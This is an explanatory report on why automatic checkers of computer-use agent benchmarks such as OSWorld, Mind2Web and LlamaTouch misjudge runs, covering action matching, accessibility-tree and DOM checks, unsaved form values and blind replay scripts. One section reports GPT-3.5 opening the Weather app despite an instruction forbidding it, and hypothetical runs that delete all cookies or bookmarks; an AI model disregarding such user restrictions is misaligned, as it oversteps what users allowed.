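# Why automatic checks of computer-use agents go wrong: action sequences, interface state, output files and timing

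## How a computer-use agent is tested and what a checker can see

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in ordinary software, such as correcting a spreadsheet, filing an expense claim or changing a browser setting. It looks at the screen, moves the mouse and types, and some agents also run commands or call functions that an application offers to other programs. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring them. A benchmark can have hundreds of tasks, and reviewing every run by hand takes too long, so a program called a checker usually decides whether a run succeeded. The success rates that AI companies publish are mostly based on checkers' results.

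The checker works from a small part of what happened, such as a saved file, a web address, the label on a button or a list of clicks. Sometimes that is not enough to tell whether the agent did the job. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong.

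### Observing and acting

*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop. It models each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a series of decisions by an agent that sees only part of the situation. The computer's state covers everything on it, from the open windows to the contents of memory. The agent receives an observation of that state and responds with an action, which changes the state, and the loop repeats with a new observation. In OSWorld an action is a short piece of Python code that controls the mouse or keyboard, such as a right click at pixel (300, 540) or the key combination Ctrl+Alt+T.

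The simplest observation is a screenshot of the whole desktop. OSWorld can also supply the accessibility tree, a structured list of interface elements (each with its role, name, value and state) that applications expose for screen readers and other software. For web pages, a third source is the document object model (DOM), the browser's tree of everything on the page, including elements that are not displayed. Each source is incomplete, so a checker that draws on any of them can miss information. Dong and colleagues point out that the DOM carries meaning that may not be visible in the pixels, while a screenshot shows visual relationships that the accessibility tree lacks.

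A trajectory is the record of what the agent saw and did during one run, in order. Some benchmarks release trajectories with every screenshot and the agent's written reasoning. Others keep much less, and a log without screenshots, tool responses or timestamps may not contain enough information to work out why a run failed.

The agent normally ends a run itself. OSWorld adds three special actions to the clicks and keystrokes: WAIT, DONE for a finished task and FAIL for a task that the agent judges impossible. DONE is the agent's completion claim, and it triggers the check. If the agent never signals that it has finished, the run stops at a step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100, according to *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the company Yutori's copy of the official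 results. Presumably the limit cut short many of the runs that failed at 15 steps.

### One OSWorld task from start to verdict

In one example task from Xie and colleagues, the agent must delete Amazon's cookies, the small records that the website leaves in a browser to recognise a returning visitor.

Before the agent starts, OSWorld follows a configuration file to prepare a virtual machine, which is a complete simulated computer that runs as a program on another computer. OSWorld restores the machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of its entire state. Set-up commands can then download files, open applications and arrange windows. The benchmark's designers wanted many tasks to begin in the middle of someone's work, with programs already open, because that is when people tend to ask for help. In the cookie task, the set-up must also leave some Amazon cookies in the browser, because otherwise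 an agent that did nothing would pass.

The agent might then open Chrome's settings, find the page that lists stored site data, search for Amazon, delete the entries and issue DONE. Other routes lead to the same result, and OSWorld does not require a particular one.

After the agent stops, OSWorld may carry out post-processing, which alters the machine so that the checker can reach the evidence. It saves a file, brings a window to the front or reopens an application. A function called a getter then fetches the evidence, in this case the cookie data from the virtual machine. A second function compares the evidence with what the task requires, here that no Amazon cookies remain, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Some tasks also allow a decimal in between for partial success.

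Other tasks use the same two functions on different evidence. For a spreadsheet task, the getter fetches the finished file and a reference answer, which is the stored file or value that the designers regard as correct. For a navigation task, it fetches the accessibility tree, which the comparison function uses to check whether the right page is open. If the right answer changes from day to day, as a paper's citation count can, the getter looks up the current value at the time of the check. For an impossible task, the agent gets full marks if its last action is FAIL. Nine co-authors wrote these checks by hand, including 134 different evaluation functions.

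Let *s* be the state of the machine after post-processing, *g* the function that fetches evidence, *e* the expected result and *m* the function that compares them. Except for the impossible tasks, the verdict is *m*(*g*(*s*), *e*). In the formal model the reward depends on the whole state *s*, but the working checker has only *g*(*s*). Suppose one agent deletes only Amazon's cookies and another also deletes the user's bookmarks. If *g* fetches only cookie data, both runs produce the same evidence and get the same score, however well *m* is written.

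### From the user's goal to the verdict

Every verdict of this sort rests on a chain with five links:

1. What the user wanted. The instruction expresses it, usually in a sentence or two that leave a lot out. Somebody who wants Amazon's cookies gone probably wants to stay logged in everywhere else.
2. The state inside the application. For the cookie task this is the set of cookies that the running browser actually holds.
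3. What the application displays or saves. The browser shows a list on its settings page and keeps a file on disk, and either can lag behind the cookies it holds in memory.
4. What the checker captures, and when. It may copy the file or read the page, a second after DONE or a minute after.
5. The rule that the checker applies to what it has captured.

The agent is responsible only for the state inside the application. The software and the people who built the benchmark determine whether the browser has written the deletion to disk, whether the checker copies the file too early, and whether the rule interprets the instruction fairly.

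Each kind of checking failure occurs at one of these links. Comparing the agent's actions with a recorded series of clicks leaves out the application's state, so an agent that reached the right state another way can fail. A screen check goes wrong when the display does not match the application's state, and a file check goes wrong when the application has not saved the relevant data. A check can also run at the wrong time. Even when the evidence is sound, the rule applied to it can be wrong. For example, a rule that checks only that Amazon's cookies are gone would pass an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser.

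Dong and colleagues take a wider view, treating a benchmark score as the output of a four-stage pipeline: task construction, observation of the trajectory, scoring and reporting. Their pipeline includes problems beyond any single verdict, such as test answers that leak into a model's training data, or a success rate that combines failures with different causes. The five-link chain is more useful for checking whether a particular verdict is right, because it shows where to look.

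### Three kinds of external check

Checkers differ mainly in which evidence they capture. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides existing methods into action matching, interface matching and output matching, and calls all three external state matching. Its own method instead attaches code to the running application and takes signals from inside it. The paper classifies 15 earlier benchmarks, more than half of which combine several kinds of check.

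| Kinds of check | What the checker compares | Benchmarks that Yan and colleagues list |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | The agent's steps with an expected sequence | AndroidArena (phone), WorkArena and WebShop (web) |
| Output only | Files or database records with a reference answer | AgentStudio and AssistGUI (desktop) |
| Interface and output | The state of the interface, and files or records | OSWorld, WindowsAgentArena and VisualAgentBench (desktop), WebArena and VisualWebArena (web), LlamaTouch and B-MoCA (phone) |
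| Action and interface | Steps, and the state of the interface | A3 (phone) |
| Action and output | Steps, and files or records | AgentBench (desktop) |
| All three | Steps, interface, and files or records | AndroidWorld (phone) |

Output matching is the most common method, used alone or in combination by 11 of the 15 benchmarks. Nine use interface matching, always with another method, and six use action matching.

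These labels need some caution. Yan and colleagues put WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, under action matching. Dong and colleagues describe its checker as a program that inspects particular ServiceNow records and fields, which would make it output matching. Their description is probably the better guide, because it is more specific about what the checker reads and comes from a study that compared each benchmark's evidence with the recorded runs. Yan and colleagues' table and text also differ in places. The table puts LlamaTouch and VisualAgentBench under interface and output matching, but the text also cites both as examples of action matching. The text includes WebShop among the benchmarks that inspect the interface, although the table puts it under action matching.

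The categories fit individual checks better than whole benchmarks. OSWorld's cookie task uses output matching and its navigation task uses interface matching, while its impossible tasks, which are scored only on whether the agent issued FAIL, look more like action checks. Some checks don't fit any category well. In AssistantBench, one of the five benchmarks that Dong and colleagues audited, the agent answers questions about the open web and the checker compares its written reply with a reference answer. The reply is a kind of output, but it leaves no trace in any application's files.

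### Wrong verdicts and what they do to a score

A verdict can go wrong in two directions.

| | The checker passes the run | The checker fails the run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did the task | Correct pass | False negative |
| The agent did not do the task | False positive | Correct fail |

A false negative occurs if the agent deletes the cookies but the checker then reads an out-of-date file and marks the task as failed. If the agent instead deletes every cookie in the browser and passes, that is a false positive, assuming the user wanted to keep the others. The rows of the table depend on what counts as doing the task, which the instruction may not specify.

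There are also broken tasks, which no agent could complete because the instructions are infeasible, the reference answer is out of date or the test machine interferes. A failing verdict on such a task is narrowly accurate, since the agent did not do what the user asked, but it is not evidence about the agent. Dong and colleagues count these verdicts as wrong but separate them from false negatives.

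The effect of such errors depends on how high the scores are, and scores on OSWorld have risen fast. In 2024 the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark. Yutori's copy of the leaderboard, dated 7 August 2026, puts the best single model, Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%. The top score, 90.2%, belongs to an agent from the Chinese company Intelligence Indeed that combines a model with additional software. Each August figure comes from a single run, so the leaderboard doesn't show how much these scores would vary between runs. One of the few entries with two runs has a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

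An agent can also score higher on final results than on the steps along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* (Yi Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether the agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% by that measure and 83.4% on OSWorld. An agent may reach the right result by a route that skips a subgoal, and the judging models can make mistakes, so the gap does not necessarily mean that OSWorld passes bad runs.

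OSWorld 2.0, the much harder successor, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the strict score counts a task only if every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. More recent results are hard to compare with these. The leaderboard of Steel, a company that supplies browsers for AI agents, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% strict and 77.9% partial, but Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives that model 72.6%, which Steel lists as a partial score on an offline subset of the tasks. The official leaderboard might have provided comparable results, but it had not been updated since 25 June when Yutori's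 *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) appeared in early September.

Checker errors matter more as agents' scores rise. Suppose that ten of OSWorld's 369 tasks have checkers that reject correct work. Those ten would make up about 3% of the 324 failures of an agent that scores 12.24%, but more than a quarter of the roughly 36 failures of an agent that scores 90.2%. The 4.2-point gap between the two leading entries in August is only about 15 tasks.

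More generally, let *p* be the share of runs that completed the task, *a* the share of those that the checker wrongly fails, and *b* the share of unsuccessful runs that it wrongly passes. The published success rate is then *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*. With both error rates at 5%, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 86%, and one that succeeds 20% of the time scores 23%. The checker's errors lower the strong agent's score and raise the weak one's, which narrows the gap between them. Most of the error comes from false negatives when success rates are near the top of the scale, as they now are on OSWorld-Verified, and from false positives when they are near the bottom.

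OSWorld 2.0 can still produce false negatives despite its low strict scores, because a task has about 27 checkpoints on average and a strict pass requires all of them. If each checkpoint had a 1% chance of rejecting correct work, and these errors were independent (which is probably not quite true), a flawless run would pass all 27 only about 76% of the time.

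## Comparing the agent's actions with a recorded sequence

Action matching compares an agent's steps with a demonstration, which is a recording of a person doing the same task. The checker needs no access to the application's files or memory. With some datasets, it needs only the screens saved during the demonstration, not a working application. Most of the large collections of web and phone tasks built around 2023 relied on action matching, and some newer work does too.

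### How step-by-step matching works

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Crowd workers demonstrated each task while a recording tool saved the pages they visited. Each action consists of a page element, such as a button, and an operation (click, type or select). Typing and selecting also need a value, such as a date.

At each step the agent gets the instruction, the saved page and the demonstrator's earlier actions. It proposes one next action, and the checker compares this with the recorded one. The test then moves to the next recorded page, whatever the agent proposed. The agent never touches a live website, so it cannot see the result of a mistake or correct it. Deng and colleagues used four measures:

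- Element accuracy is the share of steps in which the agent chose the recorded element or one that the designers accept as equivalent.
- Operation F1 measures how far the words of the proposed operation, including any typed value, overlap with the recorded ones.
- Step success rate is the share of steps with both the element and the operation right.
- Success rate is the share of tasks with every step right.

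If a demonstration has *L* steps, and *m*ₜ is 1 when step *t* matches and 0 otherwise, the score for the whole task is the product *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*_L, so a single mismatch makes it zero. In the original experiments, the model with the best step success rate got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks from familiar websites, but only 5.2% of whole tasks.

Step-level measures can also overstate an agent's ability. Most recorded operations in Mind2Web are clicks, and *Ponder & Press* (2024) reports that answering "click" at every step gives an operation F1 above 80%.

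On a phone, an action is often a point on the screen, so the checker needs some tolerance. In *Android in the Wild* (2023), a dataset of 715,000 recordings, two taps match if they are no more than 14% of the screen apart, or if both land inside the same element's box after the checker enlarges it to 240%. Two scrolls match if both are vertical or both are horizontal. As written, that rule accepts a scroll up in place of a scroll down.

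Loosening matching rules to avoid false negatives tends to cause some false positives. The rules in *Learning with Challenges* (2026), a paper on training phone agents, require the scroll direction to agree, but they treat "tap" and "touch" as the same action and ignore capitals and punctuation in typed text. They also accept text with a similarity score of only 0.5, where 1 means identical. By the usual definition of that score, an agent that typed 500 instead of 50 would score 0.67 and pass.

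### The argument for matching

Action matching is used partly for practical reasons. *Android in the Wild* uses it, despite some loss of accuracy, because it is cheap and reproducible. Watching agents live takes constant attention, and human reviewers make mistakes. A test on saved pages also cannot place a real order or change someone's profile.

The method relies on the assumption that a correct run should resemble a demonstration by someone who knows how to do the task, so a deviation should signal an error. Passing a run also requires the assumption that an agent that repeats the recorded actions will get the recorded result.

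Some evidence supports comparing actions with a recorded sequence. In *Android in the Wild*, people reviewed about 350 runs by one agent under four test conditions. The agent's partial score, the share of its actions that matched, tended to rise and fall with the human verdicts, although the share of runs that matched completely was lower than the share that people judged correct. Partial matching may therefore be good enough to compare conditions, especially when tasks are short. However, the agent had learned from the same collection of demonstrations, which probably made its correct runs look more like the recorded ones than another agent's would.

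### Correct runs that look different

If an agent can fill in a form's four fields in any order, and can fill each one with the mouse (by choosing from a list, say) or the keyboard, there are 4! = 24 orders and 2⁴ = 16 combinations of methods. A demonstration therefore records one of 24 × 16 = 384 correct sequences.

Agents don't choose among the 384 at random. Most would probably start at the top, as most people do. An agent with the same habits as the demonstrator will match far more often than one time in 384, so the score partly measures shared habits.

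Partial credit doesn't solve this. Suppose an agent always fills the form correctly but picks the next empty field at random. Leaving aside the choice between mouse and keyboard, its chance of matching the recording is 1/4 at the first step, then 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The average of these is an expected step success rate of 52% for an agent that makes no mistakes.

Shell commands and tool calls widen the difference between the agent's actions and the recording. An agent might rename fifty files with one command, or submit the whole form with one call to a function the application provides. A recorded series of clicks has no step to compare with either. Yan and colleagues object that interface checks suit agents that work through the screen but not those that call functions. This objection applies even more strongly to recorded clicks.

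In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) measured the difference on 90 Mind2Web tasks. They scored several agents against the demonstrations, then ran them on live websites while a person judged whether each task was complete. Their own agent, SeeAct, used OpenAI's GPT-4V model to read screenshots.

| Agent | Success on live websites | Every step matches | At most one mismatch |
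|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, with a person locating the elements | 51.1% | 13.3% | 27.8% |
| SeeAct | 37.8% | 3.3% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4 | 13.3% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 8.9% | 4.4% | 24.4% |

SeeAct's success rate on live websites was more than eleven times the rate measured by comparing its actions with recorded demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to tasks that can be completed in several ways. Some of the gap must have other causes, because an agent on a live site can notice an error and recover, and because the researchers updated or replaced outdated tasks.

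The ranking also changed, with FLAN-T5-XL beating GPT-4 on matching but losing to it on live sites. With no mismatches allowed, FLAN-T5-XL passed four of the 90 tasks (4.4%) and GPT-4 passed one (1.1%). That gap would be weak evidence alone, but FLAN-T5-XL also led by 22 tasks to 11 when one mismatch was allowed. FLAN-T5-XL had trained on Mind2Web demonstrations, which probably taught it the demonstrators' habits as well as the tasks, while GPT-4 had seen only a few examples.

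### Harmless deviations

An agent that follows the recorded plan can still open the wrong menu, close it and carry on. Step-by-step matching fails the run from that point because every later action is out of position. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this in AndroidArena, a benchmark of 221 phone tasks described in *Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents*. Their annotators recorded the shortest route they could find and replayed it with a script to confirm that it worked. The checker then looked for the longest common subsequence, the longest list of actions that appears in the same order in both the recording and the agent's run, with gaps allowed.

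In the paper's example, the demonstration is ABCDEFG and the agent does AXYBUVWEFFFGZ. A position-by-position comparison matches only A. The longest common subsequence is ABEFG, five of the seven recorded actions. The benchmark's completion ratio divides the position of the last matched action by the length of the demonstration, which gives 7/7. Xing and colleagues regard the run as a valid way to do the task, so the full score is right here. But the run would get the same score if C and D had been essential, or if Z had undone everything. For its headline success rate, AndroidArena instead had GPT-4 read the record of each run and decide whether it succeeded.

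A check that tolerates extra actions can still wrongly fail an agent that replaces a recorded action with an equivalent one. Android's own back button and an app's back button often do the same thing, but *Android in the Wild* counts them as different actions because they are in different places.

*LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of matching on live phone apps. Four agents attempted 496 tasks, and people judged 121 of the runs successful. Step-by-step matching recognised none of these successes, and subsequence matching, with the whole demonstration required in order, recognised one.

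Both methods still agreed with the human verdict on nearly 94% of all runs. But about 94% of the runs had failed, so a checker that marked every run as a failure would score about the same. That checker's accuracy would fall towards zero as agents improved.

### Matching only the essential states

Zhang and colleagues proposed comparing the states a run passes through instead of its actions. Their example is an instruction to open Microsoft Excel on a phone, installing it if necessary, and go to the login page. The essential states are Excel being open at some point and the login page appearing, because both must occur whatever route the agent takes. Installation is not an essential state because the app may already be on the phone.

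Annotators still record a demonstration, but then mark only the screen elements that show progress or completion. For a task to empty a shopping cart, they mark the text saying the cart is empty. They also specify how closely each element must match, since a search for "Excel" can be as good as one for "Microsoft Excel". After the agent's run, the checker goes through these essential states in order and looks for a screen from the run that satisfies each. It first checks whether the screen from the run and the one from the demonstration show the same page of the app, allowing for changing content, and then compares the marked elements.

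This was a large improvement. The checker recognised 96 of the 121 successful runs, or 79%. But the paper's percentages imply that it passed 171 runs in total, including 75 that people had judged to be failures. One possible reason is that 441 of the 496 tasks have essential states on only one screen, which may be weak evidence that the agent did everything the instruction required.

Annotators can also reintroduce the same problem by marking an action as essential when the task doesn't always require it. If the demonstration for "delete YouTube" includes a press on the Uninstall button, an annotator may mark that press as essential. On a phone without YouTube, the task is already complete, but the run fails because the agent did not press the button. The method also does not work on some apps that display web pages in a way that hides the list of elements from the checker.

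Another fix is to record several ways to complete each task. *AndroidLens* (2025) counts a step as correct if it matches any of several valid demonstrations. It also reports the average share of milestones that an agent reached, because almost every agent scored close to zero on complex tasks when the whole process had to be correct.

*PSPA-Bench* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents each phone task as a graph of small instructions, in which any path from start to finish is a valid way to complete the task. A language model assigns each of the agent's actions to an instruction, and the checker picks the path that fits best. An instruction counts as complete no matter when the agent carried it out, so the order of the four form fields would no longer affect the score. The designers must still think of every path in advance, and an agent that finds one they missed loses credit.

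### When the instruction prescribes the method

Sometimes the user cares how the agent does the task. AndroidArena has 35 tasks with restrictions such as not pressing the payment button or not opening a page that contains sensitive information. In one, the agent must find the weather forecast without using the Weather app. GPT-3.5 opened the Weather app anyway, while GPT-4 searched the web. Both routes can end with the same forecast, so a checker has to examine the actions as well as the answer to tell them apart.

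A checker seldom needs the agent's actions to match a demonstration in full. To enforce a ban, it only has to look for the forbidden action. The essential-state method can also check individual actions. Zhang and colleagues required a particular click in 93 of their 496 tasks, for cases where the screen does not show enough to confirm the result. Comparing the whole sequence makes sense when the instruction lists the steps, as in a software test that somebody must follow exactly.

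### Replaying a recording without looking at the screen

The remaining assumption is that an agent which repeats the recorded actions will get the recorded result. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. For each task, they stored the actions from a leading model's successful run in a script of about one megabyte. The script repeated the clicks, taps and keystrokes without receiving any images of the screen. The benchmarks scored it with their normal checkers, which check results rather than actions.

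| Benchmark | Source model | Source model's score | Blind script's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 of 201 phone tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The half-point lead on OSWorld is only about two tasks, so it is fair to say the script matched the model there. On MobileWorld, the script did clearly better. D'Oro and colleagues used 96 of MobileWorld's tasks because the others were broken or needed services that they could not run reliably.

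A blind script can score higher than the model it was recorded from because it can be built from the model's successful attempts. Suppose the model succeeds on task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the researchers record *k* independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ. In a deterministic environment, where the same start and the same actions always lead to the same end, a stored success will work every time. The script's expected score is therefore the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ over all tasks. This average is the model's pass@k, a measure from code generation that counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts solves it.

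A benchmark with three tasks shows the effect:

| Task | Model, one attempt | Script, from 3 recorded attempts | Script, from 10 recorded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| B | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 46.7% | 62.5% | 66.6% |

More recordings bring the script closer to a perfect score on every task the model can ever solve, but never help with task C. Pass@k is a reasonable measure for code because a programmer can test ten candidate programs and keep the one that works. A computer-use agent changes the machine as it works, so someone who asks it to make a payment needs the first attempt to succeed.

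DigiWorld, the benchmark that D'Oro and colleagues built, removes the conditions that the script depends on. It has 15 purpose-built Android apps and 387 task templates, such as sending a given amount to a given person. Each app comes with about ten sets of data, ten visual themes and ten starting states, and the benchmark can combine these with different amounts and names. Its checkers query the app's internal data, so a change of theme does not affect the verdict. But it can make a blind script's recorded tap land on the wrong thing, as can a longer contact list or a different opening page. The script succeeded only on simple navigation, such as logging out, where the button is in the same place every time.

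A recorded sequence therefore works only while the interface stays the same. Under action matching, an agent that copied the demonstration on a changed screen would match the recording perfectly but do the wrong thing. Even in benchmarks with better checkers, a pass on an interface that never changes does not show that the agent read the screen.

D'Oro and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the right sequence. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because the script could not find a solution itself and copied one from a model that was looking at screenshots. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 45.7% on DigiWorld, where the interface varies, and it could hardly have done so by repeating fixed taps. The scores on OSWorld and MobileWorld don't show how much an agent relies on reading the screen and how much on sequences it may have met in training.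 Varying the interface is a way to find out, but it takes many runs. DigiWorld needs 7,740 per model, 20 for each of its 387 templates.

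## Reading success off the screen, the accessibility tree or the web page

Interface matching checks the final state of the interface rather than the agent's actions. The checker compares part of the interface, such as a heading, a ticked box or the address of the open page, with what the task requires. A correct run can therefore pass even if it differs from a demonstration, but the verdict depends on an interface that other people design and change, often without the benchmark's designers knowing.

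### Finding an element and comparing it

The crudest method is to compare a screenshot of the final screen with a reference image, either pixel by pixel or with a similarity score. This works for anything visible, but the tolerance is hard to set. The default screen in OSWorld (Xie et al.) has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, or about 2.07 million. A 16 × 16 pixel checkbox covers 256 pixels, or 0.012% of the screen. A different time on the clock or a slightly different font can change as many pixels, so a threshold loose enough to ignore those differences may also ignore whether the agent ticked the box. The checker can instead compare just the area around the checkbox, but this works only if the checkbox stays in the same place.

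A checker can search the accessibility tree for an element with a given role and name, such as the checkbox called "Block third-party cookies", and read its state without depending on pixels. When an OSWorld task asks for a new email in Thunderbird, an email program, the checker reads the contents of the composing window from the tree before the message is sent.

On web pages, checkers usually use a selector or locator, an instruction for finding an element in the DOM. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which extends the WebArena benchmark of self-hosted websites, describes how this works in WebArena. After the run, the checker uses locators to extract information from chosen page elements and compares it with the right answer.

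A checker can also check the page's URL instead of its content. For one OSWorld task, the checker accepts any tab whose URL is a Google search for "nereida", whatever comes after the query, but it would reject the same search if another parameter came before the query.

All four methods can fail because the checker can no longer find what it is looking for, because the interface never exposed the information the check needs, or because the display does not match what the application has stored.

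### An element that has moved

XPath is a notation for locating an element in a page's tree. An absolute XPath lists every step from the top of the page down, with a number wherever several elements of the same type sit side by side. Suppose a booking page shows the total price at `/html/body/div[2]/span`. This means the span (a short piece of text) inside the second div (a general-purpose block) in the body of the page. One day the site's owners add a cookie banner at the top:

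| Block | Before the banner | After the banner |
|---|---|---|
| `div[1]` | Site header | Cookie banner |
| `div[2]` | Booking details, with the price | Site header |
| `div[3]` | None | Booking details, with the price |

The path now leads into the site header. If the header contains no span, the checker finds nothing. If it does, the checker may compare the words "Sign in" with the expected price. Either way the checker fails the agent, although a person would see the same booking page with a strip across the top. A rule that only tests whether an element exists can also wrongly pass a run because there is an unrelated element at that path.

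Epoch AI found a check of this kind in OSWorld. The task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York City for two adults next weekend, and the checker uses exact, absolute XPaths to look for elements on the TripAdvisor page the agent reached. Epoch AI warns that a change to the site's structure would make the task unsolvable, but does not report that this has happened. It reviewed a version of OSWorld from after the large repair of July 2025, so the repair left at least one very fragile check in place.

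A selector can rely on less of the page. `//*[@id="total-price"]` matches an element with that identifier anywhere on the page, so it still works with the banner but fails if a developer renames the identifier. A query for the button called "Book now" can still work after a complete redesign, unless the site changes the wording or shows the page in another language.

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) gives some idea of how much page structure can change. It includes an encyclopaedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions with the same content. Five versions imitate web design from different periods since about 2000, and the sixth is a plain baseline. The deepest element on a shop page is on average about 8.5 levels down in the oldest version and 15 in the most modern. An absolute path written for one of these two versions would almost certainly fail in the other.

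When a selector finds nothing, the cause may be that the agent never reached the right page or that the page has changed. Many checkers would return 0 in both cases. Ishmam and Marino's checker raises an error when it breaks down, which keeps some faults out of the agent's score, but it would not catch a selector that runs normally and finds the wrong element. A more general safeguard is to replay a known correct run periodically and see whether it still passes.

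### Facts that the interface does not expose

An accessibility tree contains what an application's developers put into it. *Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how complete these trees are on macOS. People compared the elements in each tree with those on the screen for 452 randomly chosen applications and 99 popular ones.

| What the tree contains | Random applications | Popular applications |
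|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the close, minimise and maximise buttons | 32.7% | 17.7% |
| Some elements, or elements with wrong positions or missing groups | 37.8% | 45.9% |
| Every element, correctly placed and grouped | 29.4% | 36.4% |

The top row matters most for checking, because no query can succeed on an almost empty tree. The other two rows are harder to interpret. A checker can often manage without correct positions or groups, so some of the partly covered applications would be good enough. But a checker usually needs both names and values. Muryn and colleagues note that these are often missing, and the reviewers did not consider whether elements had descriptions.

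Elements of Android apps often lack text labels. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, counted how many of the elements that need a text description have one. In AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded phone tasks, 57.27% did. For input controls such as text fields, checkboxes and switches, the share was 27.21%, or 30.99% if the grey hint text in an empty field counts as a name. The overall figure is a lower bound because the count includes decorative pictures that need no description. In a 2017 collection the share was 17.74%, but the two collections cover different kinds of apps and were recorded differently, so they don't show how labelling has changed over time.

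A checker can sometimes read an element that has no name. An unnamed checkbox can still have a ticked or unticked state in the tree, and a checker that knows the checkbox's position can read that state. But the position may change, which is also the weakness of an absolute XPath. Benchmarks may also do somewhat better than these averages suggest, because checkers often read the same elements that agents operate, and those may have descriptions more often. Among tappable graphics without text in AndroidControl, those that people used in the demonstrations had descriptions 9.0 percentage points more often than the others on the same screens.

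Some controls don't appear in the accessibility tree at all. A web page can draw an entire chart or game inside one canvas element, which the DOM records as a single item. *ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that collected interface data for training agents, found that *System Settings* on macOS draws some controls in private layers that have no accessibility tree. The project ran a vision model on the screenshots and added the elements it detected. *Tactile* (2026), which describes a system for operating applications through accessibility data, reports controls that have a role but no name, and custom-built areas that appear as one large container with nothing useful inside. Reading the text from a screenshot can fill some of these gaps, but it fails on icons without words, low-contrast text and overlapping windows.

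Operating systems also build their trees differently. Ubuntu, Windows and macOS each have their own accessibility interfaces, and OSWorld uses one library to read the tree on Ubuntu and another on Windows. It converts both trees to XML, but the same control can still have a different role, name or place in each. A query written for one system may need rewriting for another, or for a new version of the same application. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents for blind people who use Windows, points out that some systems may offer no equivalent tree. Checks on saved files transfer more easily. For example, OSWorld can reuse its LibreOffice checks for Microsoft Office because both programs edit the same types of file.

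The effect on a benchmark depends on which software it includes. Xie and colleagues noticed that the quality of the accessibility tree varied between applications, but did not find this a notable problem in the ones they had chosen, which were mostly popular open-source programs. Muryn and colleagues' figures suggest that a benchmark with a wider range of software would have more trouble.

### Values that the agent has typed but not saved

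Suppose an expense claim is for £20 and the agent has to change it to £50. The agent opens the form, types 50 and issues DONE without pressing Save. The checker could look in several places:

| Evidence | Amount |
|---|---|
| Screenshot | £50 |
| Accessibility tree | £50 |
| Current value of the field in the browser | £50 |
| HTML source of the page | £20 |
| Company's database | £20 |

The claim is still for £20, so checking any of the top three sources would produce a false positive. Checking the HTML source gives the right verdict only by luck, because in an ordinary web form the source keeps the value from when the page loaded, whatever the agent types. If the agent had pressed Save and the form had stayed open without reloading, the source would still contain £20, and the check would fail a correct run.

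A false negative can also occur when the agent saves the new amount in one tab but the checker reads another tab, opened earlier, that still shows the old amount.

Reloading the page usually shows whether a value was saved, because the browser fetches the stored record again and any unsaved value disappears. This check is wrong for some tasks, though. For example, when a user wants an email ready to send, the open draft is the result, and closing the window to see what Thunderbird has stored could destroy it. The user's request therefore determines whether the checker should read the display or the stored data.

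The different views of an interface can also disagree. Muryn and colleagues found that a pop-up on macOS often leaves the elements beneath it marked as visible, and that some elements stay in the accessibility tree after they have disappeared from the screen. A checker that searches the tree for the words "Changes saved" could find a message left over from an earlier change. *Tactile* reports that some applications give no reliable sign of any kind after an action. A check on the interface can't work in those applications, however well it is written.

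### The repair of OSWorld in July 2025

OSWorld's history shows how much maintenance these checks need. Its makers released it in April 2024, after four rounds of checking that took more than 400 hours. Fifteen months later they released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) says a team of around ten people spent about two months dealing with more than 300 problems reported by users, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. If all ten worked full time, the repair took roughly 3,000 hours, several times as long as the original checking. The team concluded that reliable scoring "consumes more human resources than we imagined".

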